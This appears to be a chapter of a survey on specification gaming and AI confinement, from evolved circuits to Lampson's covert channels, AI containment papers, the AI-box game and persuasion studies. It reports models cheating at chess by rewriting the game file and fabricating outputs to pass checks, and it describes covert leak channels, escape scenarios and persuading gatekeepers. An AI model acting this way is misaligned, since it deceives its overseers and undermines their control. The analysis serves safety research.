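All these stories come from a "greatest hits" collection by Lehman and colleagues, who asked for anecdotes on mailing lists for researchers in the field, received 90 and published 32. Some of the 32 describe surprising but legitimate solutions. Nobody counted the experiments that went as planned, so the collection shows what kinds of flaws a search can find but not how often it finds them. It may also miss subtler exploits. Researchers usually noticed an exploit because the score was absurdly good or the creature looked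 ridiculous on the screen, so they could easily have mistaken one that improved a score by a believable 5% for progress.

In most of the accounts, somebody repaired the flaw and the next run gave a proper result, but this did not always work. A group of physicists wanted low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and the algorithm put all the atoms at a single point, which their model permitted. They corrected the model, but the algorithm found another physical impossibility, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

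### Circuits that used their surroundings

A simulated creature can interact only with what the simulator calculates. Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, deliberately removed that limit by testing every candidate circuit on a real chip. He used a *field-programmable gate array*, a grid of small logic cells whose functions and connections can be set by software. Thompson (1996), in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, used a block of 100 cells, whose configuration took 1,800 bits to describe.

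The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. Engineers would normally use a clock or timing components for this, but Thompson allowed neither. Each cell reacts within a few billionths of a second, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a thousandth of a second. Many people thought the task impossible. Thompson started with 50 random designs and scored each by how much its average output voltage differed between the two tones. After about 3,500 generations, the best circuit's output looked right on an oscilloscope, and by 4,100 the last stray spikes had gone. The experiment took two to three weeks.

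Thompson then found that he could hold all but 32 of the 100 cells at a constant value without harming the result. Some of those 32 had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit worked less well when he held them constant. He suggested that they affected their neighbours through the shared power supply or electromagnetic coupling. The circuit also depended on temperature. It worked perfectly over the ten-degree range in which it had evolved, but made errors at 23.5°C, when Thompson opened the laboratory windows on a cool evening, and at 43°C, when he put a light bulb next to the chip.

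In this paper, Thompson tested the circuit in a different area of the same chip. He only suspected that it would fail on other chips, though popular versions of the story state this as fact. In the new area, the best circuit lost about 7% of its score. Another member of the final population came within 0.1% of a perfect score there, and 100 further generations restored perfect performance. The circuit relied on physical details of the silicon, but evolution could adapt it to a new area quite quickly.

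In a later experiment, some evolved circuits exploited signals from outside the hardware. *The Evolved Radio* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an attempt to evolve an *oscillator*, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate, from ten transistors and a board of programmable switches. Ten of the 20 runs succeeded, coming within 1% of the 25 kHz target. Some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably. The metal tracks on the circuit board acted as an aerial, and the circuits amplified radio signals from computers elsewhere in the laboratory. These signals were steady enough over the two milliseconds of measurement to look like an oscillation.

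The fitness function had encouraged this. Random networks of transistors almost never oscillate, so Layzell had also rewarded any strong output, even noise, to give evolution a starting point. In earlier experiments, some of his circuits had come to depend on the oscilloscope he used to observe them, and failed when he unplugged it. Some of the successful oscillators stopped when somebody disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby bench.

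In both experiments, the researchers were wrong about the circuit's boundary. They thought of the circuit as certain components and the wires between them, but the score depended on anything that could change a voltage. The radio signals only came in, and sending one out would not have raised a circuit's score. Still, nobody monitors a path that nobody has listed, and some paths can carry effects out as well as in.

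Bird and Layzell argue that no simulation could have produced their radio, because a simulation's programmers decide in advance what a simulated circuit can sense. They consider this a weakness, but it is an advantage for confinement. The advantage is limited, because Sims's simulator allowed much that he had not intended.

### Language models at the chessboard

Language models have far more information about their surroundings than these searches, which had only what their inputs and scores happened to reflect. In early 2025 Bondarenko, Volk, Volkov and Ladish, of the AI safety group Palisade Research, told several models to win a game of chess against Stockfish. None of the models could win by playing well, but each worked on a computer that also held the game and could access the file that recorded the positions of the pieces.

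TIME reported the results for seven models, with hundreds of trials for each. OpenAI's o1-preview tried to cheat in 37% of its games and succeeded in 6%. The Chinese model DeepSeek R1 tried in 11% and never succeeded. Both were *reasoning models*, which developers train by trial and error to work through problems at length before they answer. None of the other five tried without a hint from the researchers. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried after a hint, while o1 and o3-mini, OpenAI's newer reasoning models, never tried.

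While losing a game to Stockfish, o1-preview wrote in its working notes that the task was to win, "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game". It then altered the stored position to give itself a decisive advantage, and Stockfish resigned. *Sore loser* (Morris, 2025) reports that some models used Stockfish itself for help. The boundary between the player and the computer holding the game failed, but nothing left the test environment. In the incidents of 2026, by contrast, AI agents reached real outside systems.

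The percentages are rough. OpenAI could change o1-preview at any time without telling its users. The model's cheating rate fell after an earlier batch of trials, possibly because OpenAI had tightened its safeguards, and Palisade left that batch out. R1 had less time for reasoning than o1-preview because heavy demand made its service unstable during the study. A model that never cheats may also not be capable enough to attempt it. In Palisade's early tests, The Decoder reported, o1-mini and some other models could not produce a coherent plan for playing chess.

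The more serious objection is that the researchers set an impossible task and asked only for a win. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) points out that this sets honesty against achieving the goal, so the result shows what models do under that pressure but little about how they behave without it. A person told to beat Stockfish and given full access to the computer might also reasonably wonder whether the test was about chess at all. But o1-preview distinguished winning from winning fairly in its notes, which makes a simple misunderstanding less likely. Impossible tasks are also fairly common in real work, and Claude Mythos Preview most often tried to get around its restrictions when a task was blocked.

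A newer experiment shows how much the request affects whether an agent cheats. *CheatBench* (2026) reran a related chess test, designed by Goodhart Labs, on two much more capable models. The agent again played Stockfish, which the prompt did not name, and had access to a chess engine. Using that engine to search for moves during the game counted as cheating. One version of the prompt said the test would measure the agent's ability to beat the best chess programs, and the other said it would measure the agent's chess ability with other players. Everything else stayed the same.

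| Test | Model | Prompt | Games with attempted or actual cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palisade Research, 2025 | o1-preview | Win, no hint | 37% |
| Palisade Research, 2025 | DeepSeek R1 | Win, no hint | 11% |
| Palisade Research, 2025 | Five other models | Win, no hint | 0% |
| *CheatBench* rerun, 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Beat the best programs | 90% |
| *CheatBench* rerun, 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Chess ability with other players | 15% |
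| *CheatBench* rerun, 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | Beat the best programs | 30% |
| *CheatBench* rerun, 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | Chess ability with other players | 0% |

The two tests define cheating differently, so the table does not show that models became more inclined to cheat between 2025 and 2026. Consulting an engine is also milder than rewriting the board. The rerun does show that a cheating rate depends on both the model and the prompt. Most of Astra's cheating disappeared once the prompt no longer required something that Astra could not achieve by its own play. The remaining 15% is harder to excuse, because a test cannot measure an agent's own chess ability if the agent uses another program's moves.

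### Blind search and general knowledge

The falling towers and the altered chess file are different kinds of behaviour, not just different levels of skill. Evolution can reach an exploit only if a single lucky change produces it or if each step on the way improves the score. Thompson's earlier attempts failed because his scoring measured only whether the voltage was above or below a threshold, so small improvements earned no credit. Layzell had to reward noise for the same reason.

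A language model doesn't need to be rewarded for each step of an exploit. It may have learned from text what a file is and that a game program reads its position from one, and it can combine those facts into a plan it has never tried. A lack of partial rewards therefore protects well against blind search but only weakly against a system that can reason about its situation.

Training that improves models' reasoning also seems to make specification gaming more common. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues objected that the 2025 chess study used a single toy setting, and built eight settings of their own. In one, a model had to summarise some articles, but one file was empty, and the automatic check tested little more than whether every answer was present and in the right format. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the check's code and then made up a summary of the missing article. In another, a model that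 had fallen short of its sales quota could reach it by recording sales that did not count.

Every leading model they tested exploited the flaw at least some of the time in most settings. They also compared four pairs of openly available models. Developers had made the second model in each pair by training the first one further, including trial-and-error training in reasoning. The second model gamed its task more often in every pair, by between 32% and 170% in relative terms. The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others, which fits the fact that much of this training consists of coding problems. Part of the difference may come from skill, since some earlier models could not get far enough in the harder tasks to exploit anything. Letting a model think for longer had only a weak effect.

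These figures measure how often models exploit a flaw, which the evolution stories cannot show, but they come from tasks that the researchers built around one. Ordinary work may contain fewer flaws, or flaws that are harder to find. Most of the models also date from 2025.

General knowledge lets people tell a system what they want, which is an advantage when setting a task. Sims could not ask his creatures to walk properly, whereas changing one sentence took Claude Fable 5.1 from 30% to zero. Instructions are not reliable, however. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that telling models not to exploit particular features of a task, or offering them a way to give up, reduced specification gaming but did not end it. Lenat dealt with the heuristic that stole credit by putting the scoring code out of its reach, so his remedy did not depend on the heuristic following instructions. The chess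 file could have been protected in the same way.

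## Lampson's confinement problem and its extension to AI

By the early 1970s, computer scientists knew fairly well how to put files out of a program's reach, as Lenat later did with his scoring code. They had no comparable way to protect data that a program must read to do its job, because a program that can read data may also be able to pass it on. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Butler Lampson (1973) asked how to prevent such leaks. Much later work on confinement, including work on AI, starts from this three-page note.

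### A customer and an untrusted program

Lampson's problem involves a *customer*, who has confidential data, and a *service*, a program that belongs to someone else. Suppose a company runs another firm's tax software on its accounts. The company wants the results without anyone else, especially the software's owner, learning anything about the accounts. The service could harm the company by calculating the tax wrongly or by leaking the data. Wrong results give the company evidence for a complaint, but a leak usually leaves no sign.

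Lampson wanted a method that would confine any program, including one written to leak. He did not require the method to keep the program working, so a program that tried to leak might get stuck.

He listed seven ways for data to get out and sorted them into three kinds of channel.

*Storage channels* are places where the service can leave something that an unconfined program can read. In the simplest case, the service saves the accounts to a file in its owner's directory. A less obvious case uses the lock that stops one program from writing to a file while another is reading it. One program can lock or unlock a file and another can check whether it is locked, so the lock can signal a yes or a no even if nobody writes anything in the file.

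*Legitimate channels* are meant to carry information out, but they may carry more than the customer intended. Lampson's example is the bill. The owner has to receive a copy, and the exact amount could encode something about the customer's data. Restricting the form of bills reduces the leak to a few bits or tens of bits.

Lampson's example of a *covert channel* is a program's effect on the speed of the computer. When the program switches between heavy calculation and reading from disk, other programs run faster or slower, and one of them can detect the change. Activity by other users adds noise, which slows the leak. But Lampson pointed out that a suitable encoding will still transmit a message reliably, however small the program's effect on the system, as long as it isn't zero.

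Later researchers classified these channels differently. In *The Confinement Problem*, a review of the first 40 years, Crowell, Ng and colleagues (2013) recount that Kemmerer counted file locks as covert channels and that Wray doubted whether anyone could cleanly separate storage channels from timing channels. Whether a list of channels is complete matters more than how it classifies them. Lampson thought there was probably no rigorous way to find every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. Kemmerer's method, which starts by listing everything that programs share, gives better assurance but no guarantee. The lack of known leaks isn't reassuring either. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2014), researchers studied covert channels successfully decades before anyone saw one in the wild.

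### Lampson's rules

A confined program must not keep any information from one call to the next. Otherwise it could collect the customer's data and hand them over when its owner next ran it.

Given that, Lampson's rule of *total isolation* is enough. The program may not call any other program, so nothing it does can reach anyone except the customer. He called this rule "quite impractical", because programs depend on the operating system for almost everything, including opening files, input and output, and taking turns on a shared processor, sometimes without explicitly asking for it. Several leaks on his list worked through these services. Crowell and colleagues take the rule to its conclusion, a program that produces no output and needs no processor, storage or network. A customer could come close by running the service alone on a computer in a locked room, but few would do this for ordinary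 work.

The looser *transitivity* rule lets a confined program call others if each is either confined or trusted by the customer. Nobody can confine the operating system, so the customer has to trust it, and that trust is justified only if the system blocks every channel.

Lampson proposed *masking* the bill and the system load, which means the customer decides what the program puts into each channel. The customer works out the bill from published prices, and the service can refuse the job if it disagrees, much as companies buy goods with purchase orders. The operating system must enforce the customer's choices on the covert channels, for example by slowing the program down or adding pointless disk activity. This can be expensive, so a customer who will tolerate some leakage can save money by instead limiting how much information each covert channel carries.

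Working systems have mostly fallen short of these rules. Crowell and colleagues describe SELinux, a set of strict access controls added to Linux in 2003. It does nothing about covert channels and takes an expert to configure. HiStar, a research operating system, closed the obvious storage channels but not the timing ones. *AgenticOS* (2026), a design for running AI agents, assumes that covert channels will remain. It releases outside requests in fixed time windows and pads outputs to standard sizes, to try to leave only slow leaks that operators can monitor.

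### One bit a second

A channel that carries only one bit per second can still leak sensitive information. In a day, it can carry 86,400 bits, or about 10.8 kilobytes, enough for roughly 1,800 words of English. It could leak a 256-bit encryption key in just over four minutes. A full copy of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, would take about 44,000 years, based on the rough size of 175 gigabytes given in *Catching Treacherous Turn* (Turchin, 2021).

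Limiting a channel's speed protects large secrets very well but does little to protect small ones, such as a 256-bit key. To protect a key, the operator would also have to limit how long the program runs and how many copies run at once, since 256 copies sending one bit per second each could leak the whole key in a second. A leak also does less harm if the signal reaches only a machine in the same locked room than if anybody on the internet can observe it.

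Even a strict limit on the total leakage may not be enough. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) supposes that Lampson's bill can leak a single bit. An ordinary program has no reason to choose one bit of the customer's record over another, and most of them are worthless on their own. But suppose that the service and its owner can both reason strategically, and that both would pick out the same fact as the most damaging, such as whether the customer is likely to default on a loan. The service can then use its one bit to answer that question, and the owner will know which question it answers, although neither sent the other a message about it.

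Schroeder de Witt concludes that capping how much information can leak limits harm only if at least one of three conditions holds: the sender doesn't choose strategically what to leak, the sender and receiver have too little in common to settle on the same damaging fact, or the remaining capacity is too small to carry that fact. When harm depends on a large amount of data, such as a full set of customer records, ordinary caps often leave too little capacity to leak it, so Lampson's approach still works.

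The argument depends on a receiver outside who is looking for the message and can interpret it. Such a receiver seems most plausible when copies of one model work on both sides of a boundary, because they learned the same things in training. Schroeder de Witt cites several studies in which language models settled on the same choice without communicating, but calls some of the evidence on coordination preliminary. The argument is a good reason not to treat a low leak rate as proof of safety, though nobody has shown how often AI systems would exploit a small leak in this way.

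### When the confined program is an AI system

Lampson's service is dangerous because its programmer may have written a leak into it, whereas an AI system may find a channel that its developers never thought of. Blind evolution found such a channel in Layzell's circuits, and a system that can reason about its hardware could search much more efficiently. Its developers also can't determine its abilities by reading its code, so they don't know how obscure a channel has to be before they can safely ignore it.

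A larger difference is that in AI confinement, the person who reads the output is one of the possible routes out. In Lampson's problem, the customer is the one person who can safely receive everything, because the data belong to the customer. Masking doesn't help with AI because it relies on the customer being able to calculate the output in advance, as with a bill. People consult an advanced AI system to get answers they could not have worked out themselves.

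The philosopher David Chalmers concluded that a perfectly leakproof AI system would be impossible or at least pointless, since even watching it lets information out. The difficulty with total isolation therefore applies even when people only observe the system. Unlike Lampson, who had no need to worry about what the service knew, Chalmers also wanted to stop information from getting in, because a system that understood human psychology could work out how to persuade its makers to release it.

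Roman Yampolskiy (2011), a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, set out in *Leakproofing the singularity* to make Chalmers's problem precise, and proposed a more secure way of communicating with a confined AI, based on questions with restricted answers. His later essay, *The AI containment problem*, lists total isolation, transitivity, masking and enforcement as laws for confining AI, almost in Lampson's words. His example of a covert channel is a processor's cooling fan, which an AI system might control to send signals. He thinks secure long-term confinement is unlikely to be possible, but that his proposal might give researchers a little more time to find a permanent solution.

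*The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) explains why an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as a person across most intellectual tasks, might try to get out even if its only task were a game. In the paper's example, an AGI learns to play Super Mario and wants only a high score. It would explore the game's bugs along with its intended features, since it has no reason to treat them differently. Human players have already used such bugs to run their own code inside the game, which lets them set the score to the largest number that fits in its memory, 2³¹ − 1. If the software around the game can hold a larger number, the AGI could raise its score again by breaking into that software. It would then be running code on a real server, where it might discover the internet and other copies of Mario with low scores.

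A lack of partial rewards would hinder an escape by AlphaZero, but in this hypothetical story every break-in raises the system's score, which makes further break-ins more likely. The last step would also require the system's goal to include scores in games other than its own.

### A container for tests

Developers would normally test a system to find out whether it behaves this way. Babcock and colleagues point out that the test itself may be dangerous if the system can already find new security flaws. They want a container in which researchers can safely test systems they don't yet understand, and this requirement makes the problem harder than Lampson's in several ways.

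Such a container has to block unintended channels, as Lampson's did. It must also keep the system from altering the logs, so that researchers can see what it actually computed. The system should not be able to remove its tripwires or study them in detail. Researchers should be able to repeat a run exactly, keep simultaneous tests from communicating, and restore the hardware to a clean state afterwards. The last requirement extends Lampson's ban on keeping information between runs to the whole computer, because a system that could rewrite a machine's built-in software might leave something behind for its next run.

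Disconnecting the computer from the internet, known as *air-gapping*, does little to meet most of these requirements. A disconnected system could still falsify its test results or tamper with its hardware, and the developers might then release it because the tests looked good.

Researchers also could not rely on existing products to contain an AI. In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017), Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy report that every major sandboxing and virtualisation product they examined had critical vulnerabilities discovered in the previous two years. They thought people could probably fix the flaws that people can find, but saw no reason to expect the products to withstand a system smarter than people.

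They also suggest limiting what the system can learn, and their list of sensitive material includes books on psychology and salesmanship as well as manuals for the computer it runs on. Security engineers usually distrust protection that depends on secrecy, but here the researchers control everything the system learns from. Developers who train language models on web text have given up most of that control. Even a careful developer faces a conflict, because a system meant to learn what people value needs information about them that could also help it manipulate them.

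### Security against usefulness

In his earlier proposals, Yampolskiy assumed that the confined AI would be superintelligent, so he called for barriers that would withstand any imaginable attack. Babcock and colleagues thought that hardly any developers would accept this burden, and sorted the possible measures by how much they hinder developers' work.

| Containment | Cost to developers | Examples |
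|---|---|---|
| Light | Similar to using a software library | Firewalls, sandboxes, virtual machines |
| Medium | Noticeable loss of speed or convenience | Preventing the system from building up knowledge of its researchers between runs; outside supervisors, tested with drills |
| Heavy | Severe loss of speed or usefulness | A few yes/no answers; running the whole system on encrypted data; a data centre in a very inaccessible place |

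In 2016 they judged that current research needed only light containment, but that a system that had shown it could improve itself would need more. They expected companies in a race to reject heavy containment because using it would put them behind. If a container makes ordinary work tedious enough, a researcher will eventually disable something important, which may leave less protection than a lighter container would have given.

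This classification assumes that adding security makes a system less useful. That loss is partly avoidable, since some measures, such as protecting logs, barely limit what a system can do. But limiting outputs always removes something, and customers pay for the outputs. Turchin grants that a very effectively isolated AI would be "rather useless", fit only for abstract mathematics problems. That may be too pessimistic, since mathematics can be very valuable.

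### Layers, and a limited number of uses

Since no single barrier is reliable, Babcock and colleagues recommend using several dissimilar ones, an approach engineers call *defence in depth*. A system would have to break the inner barrier before it could probe the next. Detectors would alert the developers to each break, so that they could shut the system down before it got further.

Turchin, who takes nuclear power stations as a model, puts numbers on the idea. If there are four layers and each fails one time in ten, independently of the others, the chance that all four fail together is

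0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001

or 1 in 10,000. Turchin uses the same figure in a separate calculation about how often people run the system. If each use carries a 1 in 10,000 risk of disaster, the chance of getting through n uses without one is

(1 − 0.0001)ⁿ

which comes to about 90% for 1,000 uses. It falls to 37% for 10,000 uses and to less than 0.01% for 100,000. Mediocre barriers may therefore be acceptable for a system that answers a few important questions, while much better ones would fail a system in constant use.

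Turchin suggests saving the most capable system for questions that need it. For example, one might ask it once for a narrower program that searches for drugs, and then use only that program. This reduces the number of uses, but a program contains a lot of information, and somebody has to check that it does only what it should. The approach also suits today's agents poorly, because an agent that writes software may take thousands of actions in a day. If each action counts as a use, the agent could exhaust the allowance of 1,000 within a day.

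Both calculations assume that failures are independent. Suppose that in one use out of a hundred, a single event defeats all four layers, such as a supervisor with full access making a bad decision. The risk per use is then about 1%, a hundred times the calculated figure, and the system is almost certain to get out within 1,000 uses. Turchin acknowledges that a sufficiently capable agent might pass every stage or find a way around them. Separate uses may not be independent either, because a system that remembers a failed attempt can improve on it. Memory resets, which the Alignment Forum's *AI Boxing (Containment)* lists as a containment method, would help with this, so Lampson's first rule remains useful for a reason he didn't have in mind.

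Turchin concludes that layered confinement could improve the odds with a system of roughly human ability but not with a superintelligence, and that any containment will eventually break if millions of systems run for many years. Babcock and colleagues also say containment is "not a long-term solution". They want it used while developers test a system and try to give it more durable protections, such as a willingness to let people correct it. This temporary use is the strongest case for partial containment. A barrier that lasts for a month of testing can be worth having even if it would fail within ten years, provided that developers learn something in that month and are prepared to stop if the results are bad.

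A short test also involves few people, whom the laboratory can screen and train. But the system could still try to persuade them, and they are the weak point in a layered design. Babcock and colleagues note that a system which gains control through its outputs may not need to break the remaining software barriers.

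## The AI-box experiment: persuading the person in charge

In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute (now MIRI), devised a game to show that people should take seriously the risk of a confined AI system persuading its operator to release it. One person plays the AI, another plays the operator, called the *gatekeeper*, and they type messages in a private chat for at least two hours. The gatekeeper knows that the other player wants to be released and can win by refusing every time.

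Yudkowsky argued on a mailing list with people who wanted to keep a very intelligent AI in sealed hardware until it convinced them that it was safe. He thought it could convince them even if it wasn't. They answered that they couldn't imagine anything it could say that would change their minds, so he offered to play the AI himself and pay $10 if he failed. He announced the first two rounds in *AI-Box Experiments* (2002). Nathan Russell played the gatekeeper in March and David McFadzean in July, and both let him out.

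### The rules

Before those rounds, the players had agreed only on secrecy and the two-hour minimum. Yudkowsky wrote full rules afterwards. The AI player may lie, and may promise anything within the story, but cannot offer or threaten anything real apart from the agreed stake. The gatekeeper has to release the AI knowingly and willingly. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words of release doesn't count, and neither does a gift that a real AI could use to escape, such as the blueprint for a dangerous machine.

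The gatekeeper must keep talking until the time is up, but may resist with good arguments, bad arguments or flat refusal, and may drop out of character. One person plays the gatekeeper and alone decides whether to release the AI, without consulting friends. If the gatekeeper asks for evidence, the AI player makes it up. For example, if the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player supplies an invented one that counts as real within the story.

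Some of these rules make escape easier than it would be in reality, and others make it harder. A real operator could test the supposed cure in a laboratory that the AI doesn't control, but a real AI system wouldn't need a formal release to escape. One AI player reported losing after two hours and 20 minutes. By then, the AI in the story had access to the medical databases of 500 hospitals and had got nanobots released into the atmosphere, so containment had failed by any ordinary standard.

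### Who let the AI out

After the first two rounds, people began offering Yudkowsky thousands of dollars if he could persuade them. He played three more times, winning once and losing twice, and then stopped playing. Another player, Justin Corwin, ran 26 rounds with no time limit. LessWrong reports that the two won many rounds but not all, and does not list Corwin's results separately.

Later players also had mixed results. *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* describes two rounds that Tuxedage won in 2013, after an earlier loss. Tuxedage first played the gatekeeper and kept a player called Fjoelsvider in the box in an 80-minute game, then played the AI and beat SoundLogic. That September, Tuxedage played the AI twice more and lost both times. pinkgothic's *How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)* (2015) recounts a round that the AI player won, and the AI player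 also won the round in *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*. In *gatekeeper victory ai box reflection*, the AI player explains that a new strategy failed against DaemonicSigil. Excluding Corwin's, these accounts cover 14 rounds, and the gatekeeper released the AI in six.

For seven of the 14, the players have said how much money was involved.

| AI player and gatekeeper | Stake | Result |
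|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Russell, 2002 | $10 | Released |
| Yudkowsky and McFadzean, 2002 | $20 | Released |
| Tuxedage and SoundLogic, 2013 | $20 to play, $40 more for a win | Released |
| Tuxedage and Alexei, 2013 | $300 to play, $750 for a win | Not released |
| Yudkowsky, three later rounds | Thousands of dollars | Released once, not released twice |

The gatekeeper released the AI in all three cheap rounds but in only one of the four expensive ones. This could easily be luck, since four releases spread at random over seven rounds would cover all three cheap rounds about 11% of the time. We would also expect this result if people release the AI more readily when it costs them little.

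### Why the transcripts are secret

Neither player may reveal what happened in a round, apart from the result, unless both agree. When a member of the mailing list asked to see the conversations, Yudkowsky refused because he expected readers to say they would not have been convinced. They would find it harder to assume they were immune if they didn't know what had persuaded the gatekeeper. One of the first readers to comment on pinkgothic's published account did react this way, recalling Yudkowsky's argument and then writing, "I would never do what the Gatekeeper did here."

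The secrecy also prevents anyone from checking what the rounds measured. A gatekeeper might release the AI because its arguments were good, because releasing it made a more interesting story, or because a release would help warn people about AI. Only a transcript could help distinguish these motives, and few exist, although LessWrong Wiki's *AI boxing* lists one round with a published log. In Byzantine Laser's forum thread *The AI Box Experiment*, one participant, a scientist, asked why anyone should believe that the rounds had taken place. Another, who knew some of the players, vouched for their sincerity but wanted somebody to run the experiment properly and publish it. Yudkowsky's two expensive defeats are some evidence against fraud, because someone staging the results would be unlikely to arrange those losses.

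### From a human player to a superhuman one

People use the game to argue that if a person can sometimes persuade a determined gatekeeper to let them out, an AI system far more capable than any person could do so more often, and with more careful gatekeepers.

The evidence that people playing the gatekeeper sometimes let the AI out comes from a few dozen rounds among volunteers, and nobody knows how many other rounds went unreported. Yudkowsky restricted his own early rounds to people who advocated boxing and said they couldn't imagine being persuaded. They suited his purpose, but they may have been unusually overconfident, and a laboratory might choose operators who recognize that they could be persuaded.

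The players were also not making a real decision, because releasing a pretend AI harms nobody. Yudkowsky did distinguish the game from ordinary role-playing, in which both sides should have a fair chance. In his game, it would have been a legitimate result if the AI player had no chance. Even so, a gatekeeper may follow an argument to its conclusion in a game and refuse to act on it at work. A real system, however, could offer real benefits and keep trying for months.

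The single-gatekeeper rule may matter most. In the forum thread, Arenamontanus passed on a colleague's objection that many prisoners presumably argue for their release but very few get out that way. Their guards work within a system that checks decisions and punishes disloyalty. Another participant pointed out that therapists talk to prisoners all the time without having the power to release them. Yudkowsky suggested versions of the game with a committee of gatekeepers but said he didn't have time to run them. A committee would help less if its members all read the same messages, because an argument that persuades one may persuade the rest.

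Yudkowsky claimed less for the game than some of its admirers do. He called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence" and told a critic that the point was to show that people were wrong when they said nothing could convince them. One genuine counterexample is enough to refute a claim that something never happens, however small or odd the sample. On this reading, the game succeeds, at least against people who are certain that no text could ever persuade them. It does not estimate how often a trained operator would give in, and it cannot show that a superhuman system would always succeed.

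### Measured persuasion

Cicero was weak at persuasion, but researchers have since tested newer language models in large controlled experiments. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, talked with a model that was trying to persuade them, and rated it again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. One of the most persuasive models, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, moved opinion by 11.8 points more than in the control group. A month after talking with GPT-4o, participants in one of the experiments still showed 36% to 42% of the original effect.

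In these experiments, models trained with ten times as much computing power were about 1.6 points more persuasive. By that trend, a hundredfold increase would add 3.2 points, slightly less than the difference between two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size. More capable systems were therefore more persuasive, as the argument from the box game implies, but the gains were gradual. The models were also well below the level Yudkowsky had in mind, so the trend may not continue in a straight line.

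Evidence is mixed on whether a system is more persuasive when it knows its operator well. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 people debated either another person or GPT-4 for about ten minutes. In some debates, the opponent received the participant's age, gender, politics and a few similar facts. When GPT-4 had this information, the odds that participants came to agree more with their opponent were 81% higher than in debates between two people. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 was the more persuasive debater 64.4% of the time. Without the information, the odds were an estimated 22% higher, a difference that could have been due to chance.

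GPT-4 was not significantly more persuasive with the personal information than without it (P = 0.07). The original paper had concluded that the information itself made GPT-4 more persuasive, but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) withdrew that conclusion in *Author Correction* after finding a calculation error. In the much larger experiments of 2025, personalisation added only 0.4 points on average. Participants in the debates recognised GPT-4 as an AI about three times in four, and those who thought they were facing an AI moved further towards its side, so recognising it did not obviously protect them.

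The best models are now more persuasive than human experts in written conversation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report four experiments with 18,978 conversations. Their human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and could win up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI moved it 4.6 points further. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% of those who talked with an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% across the groups of human persuaders.

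When Yudkowsky devised the AI-box experiment, a skilled person was the best available stand-in for a persuasive AI. AI systems are now more persuasive than skilled people in short written conversations about politics.

### An opinion and a release

An operator whose willingness to open a box rose from 2 to 14 on a scale of 100 would still refuse, so an average shift of 12 points does not mean that 12% of operators would open it. The participants also had no duty to resist, lost nothing by changing their minds, and in the 2026 experiments did not know whether their partner was a person or a machine. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) points out that research on AI persuasion has mostly covered public policy and people in the United States and Britain. Nobody has run such an experiment on trained staff guarding a system they believe to be dangerous.

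AI can also persuade people to act, but its success at changing opinions does not reliably predict whether they will. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, used real petitions, which participants signed with their names and email addresses. Talking with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. The approaches that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures, and the two effects were uncorrelated across conditions. The AI changed opinions mainly among people who disagreed with the petition but gained signatures mainly from people who already supported it. If the same holds for confinement, an operator already somewhat sympathetic to releasing the system is a greater risk than a firm opponent, even if the opponent's views would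 shift more.

Signing a petition takes little effort, and participants in the experiments with human experts could donate at most £1, by giving any part of a bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. When the researchers offered a new bonus about four and a half months later, they could no longer detect either effect. The AI's effect on political opinions also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months.

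This fading is a reason to make operators wait before any release and to keep them away from the system in the meantime, although the studies don't show how much would fade within a few days. Without such a delay, the fading helps little, because a release cannot be undone if the operator has second thoughts. Single conversations also don't show how talking with a system every day for a year would affect someone. Hackenburg and colleagues name repeated conversation as a question for future work.

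### The operator as a channel

Institutions can deny the people who talk to the system the authority to release it, just as prisons don't let therapists release inmates. This prevents only formal release, because an operator may still run the system's code, build what it designs or follow its advice. *How Do We Align an AGI Without Getting Socially Engineered?* adds that researchers under the system's influence could help it defeat the other safeguards, so opening another line of communication can weaken all of them.

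Limiting what the operator reads may therefore help more than choosing a more stubborn operator. In the 2026 experiments, the AI normally wrote about 294 words per message and replied in less than a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues held it to the debaters' pace, about 55 words every minute and a half, its effect fell by 4.2 points. It then did no better than debaters who had spent eight hours practising against it and studying its methods. It still moved opinion by nearly ten points, which is why some oracle designs restrict the kind of answer as well as its length.

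## Oracles: systems that may only answer questions

An oracle is an AI system that may only answer questions. Even if engineers closed every covert channel around it, its answers would still affect the world, because people ask questions in order to act on the answers. For example, a forecast that a bank will fail can lead depositors to withdraw their money, which can cause the bank to fail.

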